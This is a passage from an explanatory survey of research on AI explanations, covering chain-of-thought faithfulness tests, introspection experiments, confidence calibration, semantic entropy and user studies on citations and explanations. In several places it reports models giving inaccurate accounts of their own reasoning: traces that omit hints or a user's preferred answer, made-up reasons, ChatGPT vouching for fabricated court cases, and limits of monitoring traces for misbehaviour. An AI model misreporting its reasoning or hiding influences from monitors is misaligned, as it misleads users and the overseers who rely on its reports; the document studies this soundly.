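The models' ranking for faithfulness also depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the panel method, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent.

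Nobody checked the verdicts against human labels, so none of the three rates is known to be correct. The looser standard is enough for a reader who only needs a warning that the hint was a factor, but the stricter one is closer to what faithfulness means for a reader who wants to know why the model answered as it did.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another way to test a trace is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that the answer depended on the trace much more on some tasks than on others.

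In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use four tests of this kind. They cut the trace short, insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, replace the whole trace with meaningless symbols such as dots, or reword the first part without changing its meaning. The first three changes should make the original answer less likely if the model relies on the trace, but rewording should make no difference.

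The score is how much the probability of the original answer falls. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the full trace and 0.6 after the cut, the score is 0.3.

Sun and colleagues also trained models to produce traces that score well on one test, then measured them on the others. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on school-level science questions:

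| Version of the model | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Replaced with dots | Reworded (ideal score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| trained on the mistake test | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| trained on the dots test | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |

Training on the mistake test nearly doubled the score on that test. The score on the test that cuts the trace short hardly changed, and the rewording score moved further from zero. An evaluator who ran only one test could therefore report a large gain in faithfulness or a loss, depending on whether it was the mistake test or the rewording test.

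The results are also hard to interpret because good reasoning can fail these tests. A model that corrects an inserted mistake will keep its original answer, so it will look as if the trace had no effect. A model that has already learned that Austin is the capital of Texas will answer "Austin" with or without a trace. The test shows that the model didn't need the trace, but the trace may have been an accurate account of what it had learned.

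For a test that is harder to fool, researchers adjust the model's weights to remove the knowledge in one step of its trace, then ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably used that knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that training for this kind of faithfulness usually improved scores on the other tests, with gains in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on a set of logic questions. That makes it a better target for developers, though the researchers point out that none of these measures can be checked against a model's true reasoning, which is unknown. They tested three models of up to eight billion weights, all on multiple-choice questions.

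### Traces written after the answer is settled

Reasoning traces often read like a search for the answer even when the model could already have given it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by comparing three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace:

- a probe, which is a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations;
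- forced answering, which stops the trace and makes the model answer at once;
- a second language model that reads the trace so far and says which answer it has reached, if any.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader could tell the answer from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

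On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90 per cent before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text, when the model turned to a difference between two versions of the language.

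The researchers call the first kind of trace performative, but it can be explained without assuming that the model is writing for an audience. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct answers, so training does little to discourage a model from continuing to write once it could answer.

Phrases that signal a change of mind appear to be informative on average. A reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point occurred in about one step in 50 in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout, compared with about one in 22 in other traces. But the researchers found no reliable link between when a phrase appeared and when the probe's prediction changed, so a reader can't treat a particular "wait" as the point where the model changed course.

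In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the point in a reasoning trace where the answer settles. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no trace, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95 after each of five sentences. The biggest jump comes at the third sentence, which they would call the commitment boundary.

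In real traces from gpt-oss-20b, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next biggest. It came after 43 to 68 per cent of the trace, depending on the task. In traces from one of Google's Gemma models, it came after only 13 to 23 per cent. The researchers had dropped the questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, so all of these traces had made a clear difference to the answer.

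To test the two parts of the trace, they altered a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems:

| Numbers altered | Answer survived when the change came before the boundary | Answer survived when it came after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer, although it often contains expressions of doubt and apparent rechecking. Their results support a weaker claim, because altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28 per cent of the answers. The comparison also makes the later text look less influential, because the model could still read the intact solution before it when the researchers altered that text.

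If a model checks a correct calculation in its reasoning trace and finds nothing wrong, its answer stays the same whether or not the check could have caught a mistake. To test whether such checks work, researchers would have to insert a mistake early in the trace, let the model continue, and count how often it catches the mistake.

So "I have double-checked this" in a trace is weak evidence that the answer has passed a check. The part of the trace before the boundary is more informative. In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces, the model was confident in at least one other answer before the final one, and the same rejected answers tended to recur when it solved the problem again.

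### Predicting answers to altered questions

A post-hoc explanation can't affect the answer, so researchers test whether it helps people predict other answers. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect the model to approve the same applicant with twice the income. Researchers can then give the model that case and check whether it does.

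One correct prediction is weak evidence that an explanation is useful, since even without it most people would expect a higher income to help. Researchers therefore compare how well readers predict with and without the explanation. If readers predict 60 of 100 altered cases correctly without it and 72 with it, the explanation has added 12 correct predictions.

The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Boppana and colleagues cite another study from 2026, by Mayne and colleagues, which also found that models' explanations have predictive power.

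This doesn't establish faithfulness, because an explanation could help just by stating a rule that nearly every model follows, such as "higher income makes approval more likely". A different model that had never seen the case might have written the same sentence. To show self-knowledge, a model's own explanations would have to help more than those an equally capable model wrote about the same answers.

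### Whether a model can know why it answered

Sarkar argues that no such self-knowledge is possible. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates more text by the same process as before. A true account of how it produced the first answer would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind that answer. If the model can't access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them except by luck. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the model still generates the explanation in the same way.

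Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check on the first output, but the reply had no better source.

The argument is convincing about training data, because nothing in a conversation records which documents taught a model that Austin is the capital of Texas. It is less convincing about activations, because a model writing an explanation can use attention to draw on the numbers from which it calculated its answer, as long as the original text is still in its input. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this information to explain themselves.

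Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations instead of its prompt. He recorded the activity pattern that accompanies a particular concept, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated exchange, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time under the most favourable settings. It couldn't have picked up the concept from the text, which never mentioned it.

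In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. Its answers usually called the word an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, its answers more often called the word intentional and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the answers depended partly on those earlier activations, and that the reason was made up.

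These results are evidence against the claim that self-report is impossible, but a report that succeeds a fifth of the time in a favourable set-up is a poor basis for trusting a model's answer to "why?". Models also often don't report information they contain. Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59 but described carrying the 1, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term when a probe could already detect the model's answer.

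Sarkar does not want chatbots to stop producing these texts. He suggests that a system should tell the user that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer material that helps the user evaluate the answer. He also regards links to web sources as true explanations when a separate mechanism supplies them, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. His advice remains sound even if models turn out to have some ability to introspect.

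### Whether a trace has to mean anything

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University raises a different doubt, that a trace can improve answers without its words meaning what they seem to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. The training examples included traces from a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check whether each step was valid. The models often found a correct path despite producing an invalid trace. Models trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

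On this view, the tokens of a trace help by moving the model towards a good answer, and people are wrong to read them as thoughts. The experiment shows that a trace can work this way, but not that traces in ordinary English do, since models trained on human text may well use what the words mean.

Altering the numbers in a reasoning trace directly tests whether the model's answer depends on the trace's content. When Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in the early part of gpt-oss-20b's traces, 39 per cent of the answers changed. If the content had been irrelevant, the alterations should have made hardly any difference, so this model calculated with what it had written, at least in competition mathematics.

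METR makes a broader case for traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a simple hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, so METR used more complicated hints that the models had to work out step by step. The models had to do this work in the trace, where it was nearly always visible. The result from *Reasoning Theater* is consistent with this, since DeepSeek-R1's trace kept pace with the probe on hard questions but lagged behind it on easy ones.

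The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kambhampati's group shows that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, and METR shows that a model often can't hide work that it can do only in writing. Developers who monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour depend on METR's finding. But a trace can contain all the steps of a long calculation and still omit a simple influence, such as a preference for the answer the user seemed to want, because the model needs to write out only the calculation.

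A reasoning trace is least likely to show how a model reached its answer when the question is short and the model can answer it at once. That is a problem for lay users, because many everyday questions are of this kind.

### What a reader may infer from a trace

Readers can't reliably spot an unfaithful trace by studying it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do so, using five sets of traces from Qwen3. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector that used the model's activations averaged 0.749. People might do better than a language model, but they have only the same text to read. The length of a trace doesn't help either. Young found no consistent relationship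 between how long a model's traces were and how often they acknowledged the hints.

Faithfulness also says surprisingly little about whether an answer is right. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how strongly each step in a trace depended on the steps before it, and split that dependence into two parts. One part came from the earlier steps that logically support the step, and the other came from everything else in the trace. If a step follows logically from the first line alone but the model's probability for it also depends on the second, the second line's contribution counts as unfaithful. In their notation,

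unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

where *D*₁ is the dependence that logic doesn't account for and *D*₂ is the dependence that it does. On mathematics and multi-step questions, a high score consistently went with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but it had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with wrong answers.

A model can faithfully follow bad reasoning to a wrong answer or reach a right answer through reasoning it doesn't mention.

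A reason can also be sound while the advice is poor. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tried to speed up programs by choosing settings for a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. They could observe little of what determined the speed, and their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. When they tuned the settings of a machine-learning system, where they could observe more, they explained the problem correctly 30 points more often than they fixed it. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The models were explaining the task, not their own computation, and the study covers only two technical fields. Still, a user who judged the advice by the quality of the explanation would have been misled in both.

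The safest way to read a trace is as a set of claims to check. If the tenant finds the sentence "The lease does not require professional cleaning", she can check the lease. The sentence is useful even if the model did not rely on it, because her right to the deposit depends on the lease. If the trace contains a sum, she can redo it. If it contains an answer the model rejected, such as one based on a rule that would let the landlord keep part of the deposit, she learns of an objection that the final answer may not mention.

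She can also take it fairly seriously when a trace gives her student status as a reason for the answer. She can test this possible influence by removing the detail and asking again. If the trace doesn't mention her student status, that detail may still have affected the answer. In Young's tests, even for the model with the best record, about one in ten traces didn't mention the hint, and for the worst model it was six in ten.

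## Confidence, agreement between samples, and sources as signs of reliability

A long answer may contain twenty claims for a tenant to check, and she would save time if she knew beforehand which answers were likely to be wrong. Some signs of reliability can help with this without explaining how the model produced the answer. Similarly, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is useful to people who know nothing about meteorology if it rains on about 70 per cent of days with that forecast.

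### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is well calibrated when its answers are right as often as the confidence implies. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 75 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Models give answers at many levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

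ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |conf(*Bₘ*) − acc(*Bₘ*)|

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, conf(*Bₘ*) is the average confidence in the bin, and acc(*Bₘ*) is the share of its answers that are correct. In the example, one bin holds all the answers, so the ECE is |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15.

The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 35 right, then gives 50 at 60 per cent and gets 40 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75 per cent, but the two differ by 20 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.20.

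Good calibration alone doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time and always reports 75 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

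### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short written answer, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true".

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used both methods on three models that are now old. The ECE was 0.104 for GPT-3.5, 0.154 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.141 for GPT-4o mini. The AUC was about 0.75 for the first two and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, so the probabilities were informative but far from perfect.

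People using a chat product can't usually see these probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is, and it generates the reply the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often people who express it are right. If so, the model's stated confidence should be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

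The results for recent models are more mixed than that. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute for each question. These are some of the results:

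| | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that.

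The best models' stated confidence was off by about seven points on average, which is good enough to be useful. But a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used only multiple-choice questions in English, so a stated "90 per cent" may be less reliable after three paragraphs of legal advice.

It is hard to know whether token probabilities would do better for these models, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues didn't test them and developers of commercial models often withhold them. Steyvers and colleagues cite research on older models that found stated confidence less accurate than token probabilities. More recently, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested token probabilities from four small open-weight models on science and trivia questions. The AUC of token probabilities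 ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 for detecting errors that changed when the model answered again, and was lower for errors that didn't.

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident mistakes. The model then stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before.

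For reasoning models, the probability of the final answer can be misleading, because it depends on the trace as well as the prompt. If the model misreads the question at the start of its trace, it may give the resulting wrong answer a probability of 0.99. Running the model again produces a new trace, which may not contain the mistake.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Asking a question several times can reveal uncertainty that one answer hides. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this uncertainty for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary by chance. When they asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

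Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Austin" and "The capital is Austin" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a language model to test whether each of two answers implies the other. If both do, the answers go into the same cluster. Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread across clusters. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest version, which needs only the answers:

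*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of the samples in cluster *k*. For ten samples:

| How the answers fall | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| all ten agree | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| nine agree and one differs | −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| five different answers, twice each | −5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) | 1.61 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. It predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that treated different wordings as different answers. The models were older and had up to 70 billion weights.

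The clustering can separate answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program counted these as different answers and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Underestimating uncertainty is more dangerous. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain, so their entropy can be misleadingly low.

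Long answers take more work to compare, because two biographies of the same person may include different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This takes several extra runs for every claim. A lay user can do a rough version without calculating the entropy, by asking about the claim that matters most in several new chats and counting the different answers.

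### Errors the model makes every time

If a model answers "Houston" in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten samples of "Austin". The check measures whether the model's answer is stable, so it can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with errors a model has learned from its training data.

Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. Some of these lower figures are worse than guessing, which makes sense because every self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little.

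Token probabilities were also poor at detecting self-consistent errors, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.63. Probes trained on the model's activations did better, but ordinary users can't run them.

Agreement may also become a weaker test as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, the largest with more than 70 billion weights. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a larger share of their errors. The models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

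Asking a different model is a better way to catch these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. A user who asked both models would often have seen them disagree and known to look up the answer. She wouldn't have known which model to believe, because Llama may also have been wrong. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because both models may have learned the same popular misconception.

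### What models know and what users believe

Good calibration doesn't help users if they can't tell how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by asking 301 participants to estimate the probability that each of a model's answers was correct. Participants saw the questions, answers, and explanations, but not the model's token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

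In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. The researchers then selected the ratings where this wording matched the model's token probabilities:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
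| model's token probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| users, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination, AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| model's token probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| users, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration error and the users'. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because users overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Users would probably look less overconfident on easier questions.

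The discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUC, and it was large for all three models. With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities separated them much better. GPT-4o's users were almost as well calibrated as the model, yet they discriminated no better than users of the other two models.

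Users' confidence rose with each increase in explanation length, but longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, which is no real difference.

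Matching the wording to the model's probabilities narrowed both gaps. The table somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, users still had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. The experiment supports the idea, but no participant used a system that matched its wording this way throughout.

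In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their judgement of the model's answers but didn't make their own more accurate. They agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user knows the right answer or can look it up.

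Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound so confident. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences encourages models to write them. And once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

### What citations do to trust

A source lets a user check a claim directly, which a probability can't do. But it can also raise trust when nobody reads it.

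In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that a search had found for the answer or pages taken at random from other people's questions.

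Participants trusted answers more when they had citations. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though by less. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. ChatGPT had written each answer before the search for citations began, so the citations couldn't have made the answers more accurate. The extra trust came from the presence of citations or from what people inferred from it.

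Few people looked at the citations. The researchers counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which showed the page's address. This happened for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. People trusted those answers less, but checking may not be the reason, because they chose what to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted. Answers with random citations that someone had checked got an average of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance. That fits with people noticing that the pages were irrelevant once they looked.

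### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

People read sources much more when the product displays them directly. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

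One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the system's uncertainty, and a third group had no real explanation. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links, and in a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues, 22 to 28 per cent did.

Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. They used the system's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was correct and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. Half the verdicts were wrong, so they made the right choice about 69 per cent of the time, if doing more research counts as the right response to a wrong verdict. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this.

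Every group could read the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether access to it made people more discerning. It does show that explanations partly replaced reading. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations referred to the documents and people could spot a mismatch.

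Participants also judged the documents by their appearance. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was respectable, so a false document with many statistics might have convinced them.

### Why sources help less with a derivation

A source can settle a factual claim by stating the fact. For example, one document explained that a claim about windmills came from a misquotation, and that the original text said a windmill at a good site could generate as much energy as was used to build it in three years or less. A reader who finds that passage has most of what she needs to judge the claim.

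But when the model has worked out an answer, its conclusion may not appear in any source. Suppose the tenant has ruined a carpet and asks how much the landlord may deduct from her deposit. The model cites a receipt showing that the carpet cost £600, a guide that lists the lifespan of such carpets as ten years, and an inventory showing that this one was eight years old. It concludes that she owes £480.

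All three figures are correct, and she could confirm each in a minute. The mistake is in the step that combines them. The usual method spreads the carpet's cost evenly over its life. The carpet had two of its ten years left, so she owes two-tenths of £600, which is £120. The model instead calculated the charge for the eight years that had already passed. Checking every source would not reveal this mistake, and it could make her more confident in the wrong answer.

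The problem grows with the number of steps. A source that describes the method helps, but someone still has to apply the method to the case. Repeated sampling may catch an error that the model makes only sometimes, but not one it makes every time. In mathematics, proof-checking software can verify each step, but the tenant has to redo the calculation herself or find someone who can.

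## What explanations do to users' judgement

If the tenant redoes the carpet calculation herself, the persuasiveness of the model's explanation no longer matters. Someone without the skill or time to do so has to decide from the explanation whether to believe the answer. Experiments on that decision have produced mixed results, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

### Measuring users' judgement

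Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Four measures describe her judgement:

- her acceptance of right answers is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent;
- her acceptance of wrong answers is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent;
- her discrimination is the difference between the two, 25 percentage points;
- her false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 10 out of 70, or 14 per cent.

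A user who accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, and so does one who rejects everything.

False trust is the closest of these to what a user cares about, because it is how often she goes wrong when she acts on an answer. But it depends on the model as well as on her. If *a* is her acceptance of right answers, *b* her acceptance of wrong ones, and *π* the share of answers that are right, then

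false trust = (1 − *π*)*b* / [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*].

With a model that is right only half the time, the same user would have a false trust of 40 per cent, although her judgement would be no worse. Caution can also lower false trust. A user who accepts only the one answer she is sure of may have a false trust of zero, but she rejects dozens of right answers.

For yes-or-no decisions, discrimination converts to the AUC, the measure researchers use for confidence ratings. The AUC is 0.5 plus half the discrimination, so a discrimination of 25 points (0.25) corresponds to an AUC of 0.625.

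None of these measures relies on people reporting how much they trust the model. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a response by itself rated it as equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful, so a questionnaire would have missed the difference.

Researchers can also measure what happens after a user spots a mistake. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) asks participants to point out the faulty step, then measures how often the model's next answer is right.

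### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't check the answers for themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects, so they could make some sense of a solution, but the researchers expected that few of them could solve the problems.

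Each participant saw eight problems, of which DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. They were paid $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

Participants were split into five groups of 24 or 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a dual explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not.

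| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Several of the paper's claims don't match these figures. Its introduction states that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

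Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided explanation raised users' acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The paper's phrase "persuasive but not informative" therefore fits the one-sided explanation better than the trace, but "not informative" is too strong for either, because even the one-sided explanation more than doubled discrimination between right and wrong answers.

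Compared with the answer alone, the dual explanation, the trace summary and the trace all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the trace increased rejections of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The researchers, however, claim that only the dual explanation did both.

Participants who saw the dual explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than those who saw the trace. These two differences almost cancel out, so the two groups tied on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

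### How much of this could be chance

Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five percentage points. Users shown dual explanations accepted 46.9 per cent of wrong answers, with a standard error of √(0.469 × 0.531 / 96), or 5.1 points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 37 to 57 per cent.

Comparisons of discrimination are even less certain, because each one combines four such rates. The dual explanation's advantage over the answer alone is 14.6 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. That margin was calculated as if all judgements were independent, but each person made eight of them.

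The paper reports significance tests only in its appendix. In one analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between problems, people judged more answers correctly with the dual explanation than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the dual one (*p* = 0.017). Correct judgements did not differ significantly between the dual explanation and the trace (*p* = 0.933).

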